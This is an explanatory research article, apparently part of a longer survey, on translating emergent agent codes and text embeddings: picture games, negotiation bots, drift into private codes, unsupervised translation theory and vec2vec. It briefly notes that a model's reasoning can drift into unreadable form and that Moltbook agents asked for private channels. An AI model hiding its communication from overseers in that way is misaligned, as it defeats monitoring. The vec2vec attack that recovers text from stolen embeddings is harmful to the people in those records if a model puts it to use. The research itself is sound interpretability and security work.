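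Driving messages were much harder to translate. The model human identified the speaker's situation 57% of the time from translated agent messages and 77% of the time from human ones, so translated messages improved on guessing by only about a quarter as much as human messages did. The conventional criterion did slightly worse than choosing phrases at random. Agents themselves scored only 85% on this test, which suggests that a single driving message often leaves the situation uncertain. The network that estimated the agent's message probabilities may also have been less accurate because it could not see the agent's memory. This method can translate a reply to the other car's last message only if the reply makes sense on its own.

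A second driving test measured behaviour. The program replayed one person's moves and messages from an old game, translated the messages into vectors, and let an agent drive the other car.

| Drivers | Translation | Average reward | Games completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | None | 1.93 | 71% |
| Two people | None | Not given | 77% |
| Agent and recorded person | Random | 1.35 | 64% |
| Agent and recorded person | Conventional | 1.49 | 67% |
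| Agent and recorded person | Belief matching | 1.54 | 67% |

Belief matching gave the highest reward of the three translators, but its completion rate was no higher than the conventional criterion's and only 3 points above that of random vectors. Most of the agent's success evidently came from driving rather than from understanding the other car. The test also covers only one direction of translation, because a recorded driver cannot react to the agent's messages. It therefore does not show whether a human driver would avoid more collisions by reading those messages in English.

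### What the method needs, and what a language model lacks

Belief matching uses a list of possible situations with their probabilities, the agent's own message probabilities, transcripts of people playing the same game, and a fixed set of phrases. The list of situations is a problem when translating a language model's activations. A car's situation consists of its position, direction, goal and map. For a language model, the equivalent is the text it has processed so far, which researchers have. But they usually want to learn something from an activation that the text does not contain, such as what the model is about to write or whether it represents a claim as false, and nobody has a list of such states or their probabilities.

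Message probabilities are easier to get, since a researcher can run the model on as many texts as needed. However, two different texts almost never produce exactly the same activation, and a model in ordinary use adds no noise to its activations. Applying Bayes' rule literally would therefore translate each vector as "the input was this exact text". The researcher has to decide how close two vectors must be to count as the same message. In the driving game, the noise in the channel largely determined this.

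Language models have no counterpart to the human transcripts. People can drive a simulated car through fog and write down what they would tell the other driver, but no person has done the job of a middle layer in a language model, passing 64 or several thousand numbers to the next layer. Without such a record, there is no way to calculate what belief a phrase would cause if it replaced the activation.

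A stock of 50 phrases is too small for a model that writes about everything, though this is the easiest requirement to relax. Andreas and colleagues proposed composing new sentences as future work. *Neural Babel*, a blog post from 2025, describes a small attempt. One network told another, in 12 numbers, which of five coloured shapes a rule selected, and the listener was right 99.6% of the time. A third network then learned from more than a million labelled examples to turn these messages into rules of up to three words, such as "red and circle". Only 61% of its outputs were meaningful rules, 43% selected the right shapes, and 38% matched the original rule exactly. It chose each word separately, which probably explains much of the nonsense, and a translator that picks whole phrases from a list avoids that problem. It also had messages paired with their correct translations, because the experimenters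 had written the rules. *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (2025) produced whole English sentences from agents' symbols without any paired examples.

The 2017 paper suggested applying belief matching to any encoder-decoder network by treating the encoder as a speaker and the decoder as a listener. This provides a listener for an activation, but there are still no people who have played the same game. Natural language autoencoders don't need those people because a second model rebuilds the activation from the text.

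## Agents that name pictures: when a plausible reading is mistaken

Researchers often translate agents' symbols less formally than Andreas and colleagues did. They look at which inputs go with a symbol and propose a gloss, a short reading in human words. A gloss can fit every example the researcher looked at and still be wrong, as happened in a series of experiments with photographs that began in 2016.

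### The picture game

In *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016) trained two small networks, a sender and a receiver, to play a referential game with photographs. They used 100 photographs of each of 463 everyday concepts, such as cat, apple and car. In every round, both networks received the same two photographs of different concepts, but only the sender's input indicated which one was the target. The sender then sent one symbol from a list of 10 or 100, and both networks earned a point if the receiver picked the target.

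A separate network, already trained to recognise objects, turns each photograph into a vector of 1,000 or 4,096 numbers, and the agents receive this vector instead of the pixels. Their input therefore contains plenty of information about what kind of object the photograph shows, such as a beaver or a bayonet.

After training, the receiver picked the target in at least 99% of test games. To find out what the symbols meant, the researchers used an existing list that sorts the 463 concepts into 20 categories, such as mammals and weapons. They grouped the concepts by the symbol the sender used most often for each, then calculated the groups' purity, the share of concepts that belong to the most common category in their group. A group of six mammals, three birds and a weapon would be 60% pure. The best sender used 58 of its 100 symbols and reached 46% purity, compared with 19% for a random assignment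 of symbols to concepts.

A simpler sender used only two symbols. Its purity could not be high, because two groups can match at most two of the 20 categories. After looking at examples, the researchers proposed that the symbols roughly meant "living" and "non-living". They found this intriguing because psychologists had described the same division as the most basic in human concepts.

The agents might still have been relying on details of particular photographs, so the researchers gave the receiver different photographs of the same two concepts, for example a Boston terrier where the sender had a Chihuahua. Purity rose slightly, from 41% to 45% in comparable set-ups. They concluded that the symbols seemed to capture general concepts rather than low-level visual properties. A pilot study of a similar game, *Towards Multi-Agent Communication-Based Language Learning* (2016), had warned that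 successful codes might not match the meanings of natural language.

Lazaridou and colleagues also tried to tie the symbols to English words. The sender switched at random between playing the game and a labelling task, in which it learned to give photographs one of 100 English names. The two tasks shared an internal layer, and the researchers hoped the sender would start using the names in the game too. Purity rose to 70%. When the target had one of the 100 names, the sender chose the symbol for that name 47% of the time, compared with 1% by chance. An English reader would therefore have seen a different word more than half the time, although the receiver still picked the right photograph.

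### Success on pictures of nothing

Two years later, in *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) rebuilt the game's agents with the better of the two senders and examined how they represented the photographs. They measured how similar each pair of photographs was in the input, in the sender's representations and in the receiver's, then correlated the three sets of similarities. The sender's and receiver's similarities had a correlation of 0.98 with each other but only 0.33 with the input's. In the few runs where the agents never learned to communicate, their similarities stayed closer to the input's (0.58 for the sender and 0.42 for the receiver).

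Photographs of the same concept became less similar inside the agents. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the similarity between two avocados fell from 0.82 in the input to −0.27 in the sender, while the similarity between a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94. These results count against a harmless explanation, that the agents stopped distinguishing between dogs because they never had to tell one from another. If that were the case, photographs of the same concept should have become more similar.

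Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the photographs with vectors of random numbers. The table gives the share of games won, where guessing would win 50%.

| Training game | Test: same photographs | Test: different photographs | Test: random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs for both agents | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different photographs of the same concepts | 98% | 83% | 87% |

A symbol that meant "beaver" or "living" would not help an agent choose between two lists of random numbers. Yet even the agents from the harder game, which was meant to make them rely on concepts, won 87% of the time with such lists. They had evidently learned to compare the numbers themselves. A symbol might mean, for instance, that the target's numbers are higher than the other picture's in certain positions, so the same symbol could be used for a beaver in one round and a bayonet in the next.

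When the researchers switched which of two random vectors was the target, the sender's preferred symbol changed more than 99% of the time. They took this as a sign that the agents compared the two inputs. This is weaker evidence than the scores, because a sender that gave each vector a fixed name would also change symbols for most pairs.

Such a code can still produce purity above chance. Photographs of mammals and weapons tend to differ in the numbers the agents compare, so the symbols will partly correlate with the categories without standing for them.

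The noise test overturned the general conclusion that the symbols stood for concepts, but Bouchacourt and Baroni did not run it on the two-symbol sender. The "living" interpretation is therefore based on the original examples and has not been tested directly. The agents' success on noise shows that they could do the task without concepts, but their symbols may still have carried information about the objects in real photographs.

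Later work suggests that the problem depends on how researchers design and train the agents. In *Interpretable agent communication from scratch* (2021), agents that learned to process images for themselves also communicated about noise if their training did not include altered copies of the images. A new version of the 2016 sender stayed at the chance level of 0.8% on noise, but it was also much worse than the other agents on real images. The researchers could not yet explain the difference.

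The task also affects whether agents' messages have consistent meanings. *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* (2024) proves that, under mild assumptions, agents can be as good as possible at picking a target from a set even if their messages have no consistent meaning from one round to the next, whereas agents that have to rebuild the target need consistent messages to do as well as possible. This favours rebuilding as a training task, but people may still be unable to read a consistent code.

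### Messages that nobody acts on

In the picture game, the receiver must at least be using the symbols, since it has no other way to find the target. In more complicated tasks, agents can also act on what they observe themselves. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) therefore distinguishes positive signalling, where an agent's messages depend on what it observes or does, from positive listening, where messages change what another agent does.

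Suppose the receiver in the greenhouse can see the rain through a window. Whenever it rains, the sender may transmit A and the receiver may close the roof, without the signal having any effect. Someone with a record of the signals and the weather would correctly find that A is sent when it rains, but might wrongly conclude that A makes the roof close.

Lowe and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks. Two agents each chose an action, and a table gave both agents' rewards for every combination of actions. The tables changed at random each round, and both agents could see them. Before acting, the agents exchanged symbols. The researchers measured how much an agent's message *m* revealed about its own next action *a*:

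speaker consistency = Σ P(*a*, *m*) log [ P(*a*, *m*) / ( P(*a*) P(*m*) ) ].

This measure is zero if the message and the action are unrelated. In games with two actions per agent it was 0.202, and one agent's messages clearly indicated its next action.

The researchers then repeated the training but replaced every message with a random symbol before the other agent received it. An agent's messages could no longer influence the other agent, yet speaker consistency was almost unchanged, at 0.198. It persisted because the same internal layers fed both the choice of action and the choice of message, so information about the action leaked into the message. When each choice had its own network, speaker consistency fell to 0.028.

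To test whether the original agents listened to each other, Lowe and colleagues changed the message and recalculated the probabilities of the other agent's actions. In 89% of games, the result was within 2% of what they would have got if the message had no effect. The agents had little use for the messages because the reward tables already let them predict each other's actions about as well as the messages did.

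The terms are not quite standard. The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) also applies "positive listening" to an agent that processes a message and then disregards it. Even in the strict sense, signalling and listening together do not show that a gloss is correct. The picture agents did both, but their symbols did not mean what the observers thought.

### English words that change their meaning

One way to avoid guessing what agents' messages mean is to start with agents that already use English. In *Deal or No Deal*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook (2017) trained networks to negotiate over books, hats and balls by imitating 5,808 negotiations between people. They then had one network practise against another, rewarding it for the value of the items it obtained.

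The paper reports in a single sentence that the bots' language diverged from human language when the researchers updated both agents. To prevent this, they kept one agent fixed and trained the other on human dialogues after every four reward-based updates. The resulting bots could negotiate with people, few of whom seemed to realise they were dealing with a machine.

Facebook's announcement said that the agents in the abandoned set-up had "developed their own language for negotiating". According to the timeline in Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI* (2017), a technology website published an exchange between two of the bots a month later, including the line "I can can I I everything else", which does not appear in the paper. Coverage soon became more alarming, and The Independent's *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down after they start talking* (2017)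 reported that Facebook had abandoned an experiment after two programs seemed to be chatting in a language only they understood. Lewis told Snopes that nobody had panicked and that the project had continued. The researchers had stopped some experiments and changed the training because they wanted bots that could talk to people.

The strange messages may well have meant something. Dhruv Batra, another of the researchers, explained that an agent might repeat a word five times to ask for five copies of an item. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, translates a similar line, "i i can i i i everything else", as an offer to take three items and leave the rest. This reading is plausible, but neither Kahn nor the paper reports testing it. Someone with the logs could check whether the number of *i*s matched the number of items in the deal,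 then change the number and see whether the other bot's response changed.

Kahn was writing about Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where posts asking for private channels had set off similar headlines. Those agents were language models that no longer learned from rewards, so they could not have drifted as the Facebook bots did. Prompting can still change how such models communicate. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used prompts alone to elicit special-purpose language varieties in referential games, and examined how hard these were for outsiders to interpret.

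Rewarding success allows word meanings to drift because, as with the two greenhouse codes, two agents can swap the meanings of "child" and "punk", both when sending and when reading, and still earn the same reward. With *V* words there are *V*! such relabellings (*V* × (*V* − 1) × … × 1), and ordinary English is only one of them. Imitating people starts the agents off with English, but the reward does not keep them there. A language model's written reasoning can drift in the same way if training rewards only the final answer.

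Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, built a game in which they could measure the drift. One agent translated a French sentence into English, and a second translated that English into German. The first agent's reward rose with the probability that the second assigned to the correct German sentence. The researchers had a correct English translation of every sentence, which they used only to check how far the messages had drifted.

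With this reward alone, the agents developed a private code, wording that carries information between models trained together but that a human reader would not understand in the same way. One French agent described a child on a rock as "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken", and its partner correctly produced the German for a child sitting on a rock. The agent used "punk" in 15 of 35 sentences whose English translation contained "child". The training data never linked the two words, so the agents must have acquired this use while training together.

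Lee and colleagues tried two additions to the reward. A language model scored how much the message resembled ordinary English, and an image model scored how well it matched a photograph of the scene. With both additions, the reward was

*R* = log P(German | message) + β₁ log P(message) + β₂ log P(photograph | message),

where β₁ and β₂ set the weight of each addition. The table shows the results on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with a human translation.

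| Training | English messages | Final German |
|---|---|---|
| None after initial training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| German agent only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both agents, reward for German alone | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both, with image model | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Both, with language model | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both, with language model and image model | 23.65 | 27.87 |

Rewarding only the German improved the German but made the English worse. Adding the language model recovered much of the loss, but the researchers still found some words with switched meanings, because a mistaken sentence such as "a punk sits on a rock" can still be good English. They found none after adding the image model. That model had learned from photographs with captions written by people, so it already connected "child" with pictures of children. The photographs helped keep the agents' words to their usual meanings only because this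 model had already learned how people use those words.

The English still ended up slightly worse than at the start. Adding a language model trained on photo captions brought its BLEU score closer to the starting level, to 26.24 with the image model and 25.05 without it. The image model added only 1 to 2 points here, but BLEU mostly measures surface form and is poorly suited to detecting whether one crucial noun has changed its meaning.

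### How to test a gloss

Emergent communication is the study of codes that agents develop in training. Interpreting the messages has so far received little attention, according to *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026), which proposes automating part of the work. The picture agents and the negotiating bots suggest which tests a proposed interpretation should have to pass.

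A reading of a symbol should hold for new inputs, particularly ones where a rival reading predicts a different symbol. Noise is an extreme case. If a symbol seems to mean "living", a better test might be pictures of a real rabbit on a kitchen table and a toy rabbit on grass, since a sender tracking grass would get both wrong. Such tests are easier when researchers construct the inputs themselves. In *From Signals to Structure* (2026), language models play a signalling game with eight objects that differ only in colour, shape and size, so there are few properties a word could track.

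Regular structure in a code cannot replace this test. Many researchers measure whether similar inputs get similar messages. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Linking Emergent and Natural Languages via Corpus Transfer*, found almost no correlation (0.003) between this measure and how much training on a code first helped a model learn human language. A measure based on translating the messages into captions of the same images correlated much more strongly with that benefit (0.83 for Hebrew).

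A gloss should also predict what happens when someone changes the message. If a symbol means "the left-hand picture", substituting it for another should make the receiver choose the left-hand picture. Lowe and colleagues warn against simply deleting messages. Networks often fail on unfamiliar inputs, so performance could drop even if the messages contained nothing useful. The rest of the situation should stay the same during the test. If the best reply to a message depends on the situation, its effects can cancel out when averaged over many situations, and the message will appear to do nothing.

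Finally, the gloss should work for a listener who did not train with the agents. Lazaridou and colleagues tested this with the sender that had learned English names. They showed people 298 pairs of pictures, each with the word for the sender's symbol, and asked which picture was more closely related to the word. People chose the target 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the pictures did not show any of the objects the sender had learned to name, but some of its words were still apt, and all ten people who saw "dolphin" chose the picture of the sea.

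An outside listener can also expose misunderstandings that never cause a mistake between the original partners. In *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025), agents take turns as sender and receiver in a game where the sender sees only the state and the receiver sees only its own action. In the greenhouse, one agent might send A for rain while the other sends A for dry weather. Each learns the right response to its partner's signals, so they win every round, even though each responds to A differently from how it expects its partner to respond. A newcomer who receives A from both must keep track of who sent it to always respond correctly.

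In the experiments, pairs that had settled into such misunderstandings did not learn to communicate reliably with a new agent, even after thousands more rounds. Groups of three or more agents avoided the problem if all the agents could interact with one another from the start.

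## Deciphering agent languages and embeddings without a dictionary

The researchers who interpreted the picture agents' symbols could look up which photographs the sender had seen. A translator may instead have only a long log of messages and a large collection of human text, with no record of what any message was about. The translator can still count how often each signal occurs and which signals occur together, then look for human words with similar patterns.

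### What counting can settle

Suppose the sender in the greenhouse has four signals, A, B, C and D, for dry weather, rain, fog and snow. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible dictionaries pairing the signals with the words. The translator has a gardener's weather diary to compare with the log. If all four kinds of weather are equally common, all 24 dictionaries fit equally well, as both possible codes did with two signals.

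If A makes up 40% of the log, B 30%, C 20% and D 10%, and the diary contains "dry", "rain", "fog" and "snow" in the same proportions, only one dictionary makes the translated log match the diary. The KL divergence, which Andreas and colleagues used to compare beliefs, can measure how badly the others fit. It is zero for the right dictionary. For one that swaps "dry" and "rain", it is

0.4 × ln(0.4/0.3) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.4) = 0.029,

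and for one that reverses the whole order it is 0.46.

A short log can mislead the translator, because A is only slightly more common than B. In a log of 50 signals, B would outnumber A about one time in six by chance. A longer log solves that problem, but it does not help if the diary comes from a place with different weather. If it rained there on 40% of days and was dry on 30%, the translator would wrongly pair A with "rain" and find a perfect fit. The method would also go wrong if the signals stood for some feature of the input that people have no word for, as in the picture game, because it would still pair every signal with a word.

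### From agents' symbols to captions

Unsupervised machine translation learns to translate from two separate collections of text, using much more of their structure than word frequencies. Ido Levy and colleagues applied it to the codes of trained agents in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*. Yao and colleagues had earlier translated agents' messages by pairing each with captions of the same image, but Levy's method uses no such pairs.

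The agents played referential games with about 118,000 photographs of everyday scenes. The sender saw one photograph and sent six symbols from a list of 64, and the receiver had to pick out that photograph from a set of ten. Both agents processed images with the same network, already trained to recognise objects. The researchers varied the difficulty by changing how they chose the other nine photographs. The table also gives BLEU scores for the English translations, which measure overlap with human text on a scale from 0 to 100.

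| Game | The other nine photographs | Games won | Symbols used | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any | 80% | 68% | 6.85 |
| Inter-category | From nine other categories, one each | 78% | 66% | 9.21 |
| Supercategory | From the same broad class, such as cows for a giraffe | 77% | 73% | 6.08 |
| Category | From the same category, such as other giraffes | 71% | 56% | 7.41 |
| Untrained agents | | 14% | 100% | 0.07 |

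The translation program learned in three steps:

1. Train a language model on a large amount of English.
2. Continue training it on the agents' messages and on English captions, so that one network represents both.
3. Alternate between two exercises. In denoising, the program shuffles, deletes or blanks out some of the words or symbols in a text, and the network has to restore the original. In back-translation, the network translates a caption into the agents' code and then back into English, and training rewards it for recovering the original caption. It does the same with messages, starting from the code.

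Denoising teaches the network what captions and messages normally look like, and back-translation teaches it to preserve information about the input. Neither guarantees a correct translation. A network that turned "dog" into the agents' symbols for a cat, and those symbols back into "dog", would recover every caption perfectly. *Ensemble Self-Training for Unsupervised Machine Translation* (2026) describes a more visible failure of back-translation, in which a model that starts with little ability to translate can end up producing the same output for every input.

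The English captions came from the same collection of photographs that the agents had used in their games. The program never received a message paired with its caption, but the captions and messages described the same scenes. The experiment therefore does not show how well the method would work with other text, such as newspaper articles, or for someone who did not know that the agents were looking at photographs.

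The researchers scored each translation against whichever of the photograph's five captions it matched best. For comparison, they used the same method to translate Chinese captions into English. This got a BLEU score of 5.65, lower than for any of the four codes, although they had only about 30,000 Chinese captions. One of these described two zebras strolling on grassland, but the program's translation described a herd of elephants. Zebras and elephants appear in similar scenes, so their names are probably easy to confuse when text is the only evidence.

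The scores for untrained agents are a weak baseline. None of the word sequences in their translations occurred in the training captions, so these translations scored badly partly because they did not resemble captions. Real captions attached to the wrong photographs would be a harder baseline, since they would show how much a text can score just by sounding like a caption. On another measure, a model's rating of how well a text fits an image, the Inter-category translations scored 0.19, compared with 0.15 for the untrained agents and 0.29 for real captions.

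A separate check gives better evidence that the messages carried information about objects. Levy and colleagues used photographs that each contained a single kind of object and grouped them by the message the sender produced. For 67% of messages, more than half of the photographs belonged to one broad class, such as animals, and for 23%, more than nine tenths did.

The published examples, which come from the thousand highest-scoring translations for each game, usually get the main subject right. The program translated the message for a woman with a tennis racket as a man with a tennis racket, and the message for a table with a laptop and a monitor as a table with a laptop and a mouse. The mouse is a confabulation, a fluent claim that the source does not support. The researchers attribute such additions to the training captions, which were all of similar length, so the program tends to add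 details until a sentence is as long as a normal caption.

The researchers had expected harder games to produce more detailed messages that were easier to translate, but the results were mixed. Inter-category messages were the easiest to translate, perhaps because the other photographs were varied but still had something in common with the target. If a tennis scene and a cycling scene both include people, the sender has to convey the activity, which a human caption would probably mention too. The Supercategory game, which required distinctions such as telling a giraffe from a cow, led to the most varied messages and the worst translations.

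The Category game required the finest distinctions, yet its translations scored second best. The researchers suggest that the agents relied on simple cues such as camera angle, background or the size of an object, which need fewer symbols and make a more predictable code. However, they translated only three codes per game, and the gap between the Category and Random scores is within the margin of error. If they are right about the cues, some of the translations counted as successful are wrong, because the program had learned to write captions and would turn even a message about camera angle into one. It translated one Category message, a symbol followed by five copies of another, as "Two men are playing a video game together". This matched a human caption word for word, but the sender may have conveyed much less.

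One proposed test is to translate messages into English and back into code, then check how much of the original message the receiver can still use. This would detect lost information, but not a translator that swaps "dog" and "cat" in both directions.

### Pictures in place of a dictionary

Pictures can expose such a swap if the translator learns from them directly. In *Emergent Translation in Multi-Agent Communication*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents that each spoke a different human language. In one pair, an English-speaking agent described a photograph in English, and a Japanese-speaking agent had to pick it out of two. They then switched roles, and the Japanese-speaking agent described a photograph in Japanese. Half of the training photographs had English captions and the other half had Japanese ones, so the agents never had two captions of the same picture.

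Each agent has one component that turns pictures into vectors, another that turns these vectors into descriptions in its own language, and a third that turns foreign sentences into vectors. To win, the Japanese-speaking agent must learn to give an English sentence a vector close to that of the picture it describes. It can then translate the sentence into Japanese by passing the sentence's vector to the second component.

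The best English-to-Japanese translations had a BLEU score of 35.25, compared with 38.55 for a similar system trained on parallel data. On a smaller collection of English and German captions, the gap was much larger, with scores of 6.49 and 17.21 respectively.

The researchers then replaced each agent's shared picture component with two separate ones, one for describing pictures and one for matching them to foreign sentences. The agents still won the game as often, but their translations became much worse. An agent could now place English sentences in one vector space and describe pictures from another, so the vector for a sentence was no longer usable input for the component that had to describe it.

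The pictures also have to show the same things in both languages. In an experiment with single words, the researchers used image search results. Most of the pictures for the English word "fox" included a person, while those for the German *Fuchs* showed animals. The German-speaking agent therefore placed "fox" near "celebrity" and "girl". Sentences that don't describe a picture caused further problems. Given a German sentence about people bathing in the warm Dead Sea all year round, a system trained on captions produced "a man is surfing in the ocean".

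### How much common ground is enough

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, worked out when a translator could succeed without paired translations or pictures. They wanted to know whether people could ever translate whale communication, but the mathematics applies to any source of text.

They assume that a correct translator exists, that it never gives two messages the same translation, and that it belongs to a known set of candidates, Θ. For the greenhouse code, Θ would contain the 24 dictionaries. The data are *m* messages drawn at random, *x*₁ to *x*ₘ. A candidate's error is the probability that it translates a random message differently from the correct translator.

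In place of the gardener's diary, they use a prior, ρ, which gives each English text a probability according to how plausible it is as a translation. A language model could supply the prior if a prompt told it roughly what the messages were about. The prior must not rule out any correct translation, but its frequencies do not have to match those of the messages. This makes it more flexible than the diary, since agents in a greenhouse never discuss elections, while people often do. The method chooses the candidate *f* that makes the whole set of translations most plausible, by maximising

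ρ(*f*(*x*₁)) × ρ(*f*(*x*₂)) × … × ρ(*f*(*x*ₘ)).

In the paper's example, a candidate translator translates "reef" as "ocean basin". A message about returning from the ocean basin sounds reasonable. But if a later message mentions many sea turtles there, the translation becomes much less plausible, because turtles do not live deep in the ocean. The candidate could hide this mistake by mistranslating "turtles" as well, but then every other message about turtles would also have to make sense with the wrong word.

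Their main result concerns a model in which every message that occurs is equally frequent, so counting does not help. Some texts are nonsense, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow", and neither the correct translations nor the prior include them. The model treats every text as nonsense with probability α, independently of the others. Let |*T*| be the number of different texts that the source could produce before the nonsense is removed, and |Θ| the number of candidates. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen candidate's error is then at most

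(6/α) × max(1/*m*, 16/|*T*|) × ln(6|Θ|/δ).

A code with 28 words has 28!, or about 3 × 10²⁹, possible dictionaries. Suppose a tenth of all texts are nonsense, the translator has 100,000 messages, and the source has at least 1.6 million possible texts. With δ = 0.01, the bound is 60 × 0.00001 × 74.3 = 0.045. The translator would therefore have a 99% chance of finding a dictionary that mistranslates at most 4.5% of messages.

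A simplified calculation shows why so many dictionaries can be ruled out. A dictionary that mistranslates 5% of messages has a 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.5%, chance of producing nonsense on each message. Over 100,000 messages it should produce nonsense about 500 times, and the probability that it never does is about 10⁻²¹⁸. Even with 3 × 10²⁹ dictionaries to test, it is extremely unlikely that any this bad would pass. With parallel data, the error would shrink in proportion to ln|Θ|/*m*, so lacking pairs multiplies the error by roughly 1/α when the source has enough different texts.

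The other model uses relations between words. The paper illustrates it with three Welsh sentences, *bwytaodd siarc siarc*, *bwytaodd eog bennog* and *bwytaodd siarc eog*, and an English collection that includes "sharks eat sharks", "salmon eat herring" and "sharks eat salmon". *Bwytaodd* occurs in every Welsh sentence, as "eat" does in every English one. Only *siarc* occurs twice in one sentence, which suggests it means "sharks". *Eog* occurs with *siarc*, so it should mean "salmon", which leaves "herring" for *bennog*.

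If the source has *r* such nouns, English has *n*, each noun has an average of *d* relations, and the two languages agree about these relations to a degree *a* between 0 and 1, the error is at most on the order of

log *n* / (*a*²*d*) + (1/*a*) × √(*r* log *n* / *m*).

More messages reduce only the second term. The first term shrinks if the words have more relations or the two languages agree about more of them. If two animals eat the same prey and have the same predators, even unlimited sentences about who eats whom can't show which name belongs to which animal.

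In both models, complex languages are easier to translate because a wrong translation has more chances to produce something implausible, whereas a greenhouse code with four messages offers almost no such chances. The models also assume that nonsense and relations are distributed at random, which may not be true of the mistakes that matter most. A prior would favour "rabbit" over Quine's "undetached rabbit part", but only because English speakers rarely mention undetached rabbit parts.

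The theorem gives no useful guarantee for the program that translated the agents' picture codes. That program has tens of millions of adjustable numbers, so ln|Θ| is far larger than the roughly 118,000 messages it could learn from, and the bound exceeds 1. It had also learned to write captions, so fluent output is weak evidence that it translated the code correctly. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that two beings could talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural.

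### Translating one model's embeddings into another's

Text embeddings are a more promising case because the models that produce them all learned from human language. Two models still give the same sentence completely different vectors, since nothing in training determines what each number should represent, but both should place sentences with similar meanings close together.

Distances between points can play the same role as the frequencies in the greenhouse example. An equilateral triangle fits onto a copy of itself in six ways, counting flips, while a triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5 fits in only one. Similarly, if two models arrange texts in the same irregular pattern, someone could in principle align the patterns without knowing which text produced any of the points.

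Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, built a system called vec2vec that does this. They imagine an attacker who has stolen a database of embeddings but has neither the original texts nor access to the model that encoded them. The attacker has a different embedding model and knows only something general about the texts, such as their language.

vec2vec converts vectors from both models into a shared space, and from there into either model's own space. Call the translation from the unknown model to the known one *F*₁ and the reverse translation *F*₂. Training combines four requirements:

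- *Indistinguishability.* Additional networks, called discriminators, learn to tell translated vectors from real ones, and vec2vec learns to fool them. Other discriminators do the same in the shared space, where they try to tell which model a vector came from.
- *Reconstruction.* A vector that goes into the shared space and back to its own model's space should return unchanged.
- *Cycle consistency.* A vector *x* from the unknown model or *y* from the known one should survive translation into the other space and back. The loss is the average of ‖*F*₂(*F*₁(*x*)) − *x*‖² plus the average of ‖*F*₁(*F*₂(*y*)) − *y*‖².
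- *Preservation of relationships.* The similarities between pairs of translated vectors should fit those in the space they enter.

Like back-translation, cycle consistency can hold even when the translation consistently swaps two groups of texts, such as those about dogs and cats. The discriminators would also fail to detect the swap if the two groups of vectors had the same shape and size. Preserving relationships can help to rule out the swap, because it would change how close the texts are to others about barking or litter trays. In a test with one pair of models, removing either the cycle requirement or the relationship requirement reduced the share of correct matches from 91% to zero.

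The researchers trained each translator on two separate sets of a million passages, one for each model, from a collection of search queries and Wikipedia answers. They then translated the vector for a new text and checked whether the closest of up to 8,192 vectors in the target space belonged to the same text. They also ranked the target vectors by closeness and averaged the rank of the correct one, so 1 would be perfect and about 4,096 would be no better than chance.

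| Translation | Test texts | Cosine similarity | Correct vector closest | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | Queries and answers | 0.80 | 99% | 1.2 |
| GTR to E5 | Queries and answers | 0.83 | 84% | 2.9 |
| GTR to E5 | Medical records | 0.82 | 1% | 1,414 |
| GTE to Stella | Medical records | 0.85 | 100% | 1.0 |
| CLIP to Granite | Queries and answers | 0.74 | 72% | 4.5 |
| GTE to CLIP | Queries and answers | 0.62 | 0% | 3,233 |

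Granite, GTR, E5, GTE and Stella are text models, while CLIP was trained on images as well as text. The results for Granite and GTR are impressive because the two are built on different underlying models, and without translation their vectors match no more often than chance. GTE and Stella are both built on BERT, and their vectors for ordinary text match even without translation.

The two rows for GTR to E5 show that a high cosine similarity can be misleading. The similarity was almost the same for medical records as for ordinary text, yet the translator nearly always picked the wrong record. Medical records probably resemble one another so closely that a vector can be near the right one and still be closer to hundreds of others.

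Training was also unstable, so the researchers ran it several times for each pair of models and kept the best result. With 50,000 vectors from the unknown model instead of a million, a translator still matched 81% of texts, but with 10,000 it matched 1%. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) proposes a simple linear map to avoid the computational demands and instability of training against discriminators.

### From translated vectors to text

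A translated vector is still a list of numbers, and the attacker needs the known model to turn it into English. The attacker can encode any text with that model, producing as many pairs of texts and vectors as needed. The method needs no dictionary for the unknown model, but it uses these pairs as a dictionary for the known one.

The simplest way to get information from a translated vector is to encode a list of possible descriptions and see which are closest to it. For tweets, the closest of 19 topics was correct 24% to 38% of the time, depending on the models. Using a single model for both tweets and topics did about as well, at 24% to 34%. For medical records, the test was whether at least one of the ten closest of 2,673 disease descriptions was correct. The success rate was 9% to 36% when the two models were built on different underlying models, compared with at least 76% when one model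 was used throughout. When the two shared an underlying model, leaving the vectors untranslated worked better than translating them.

Jha and colleagues also used an existing program to reconstruct text from the translated embeddings of 50 company emails. For the best pair of embedding models, a language model judged that 80% of the reconstructions revealed something about the original email. One email announced that an expense report was ready for approval, and its reconstruction mentioned an upcoming expense statement, along with a garbled date. An attacker could learn the email's topic from this reconstruction but could not rely on the details.

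### Whether models converge on a common geometry

vec2vec depends on the two models arranging texts in similar ways. Huh and colleagues had proposed in 2024 that this similarity is part of a general trend. Their Platonic Representation Hypothesis predicts that as neural networks become more capable, their internal representations will converge on a shared model of reality, even if some networks learn from text and others from images. Jha and colleagues propose a stronger version for networks that have the same kind of data and training objective. They conjecture that such networks become similar enough for someone to learn a translation between them without any pairs.

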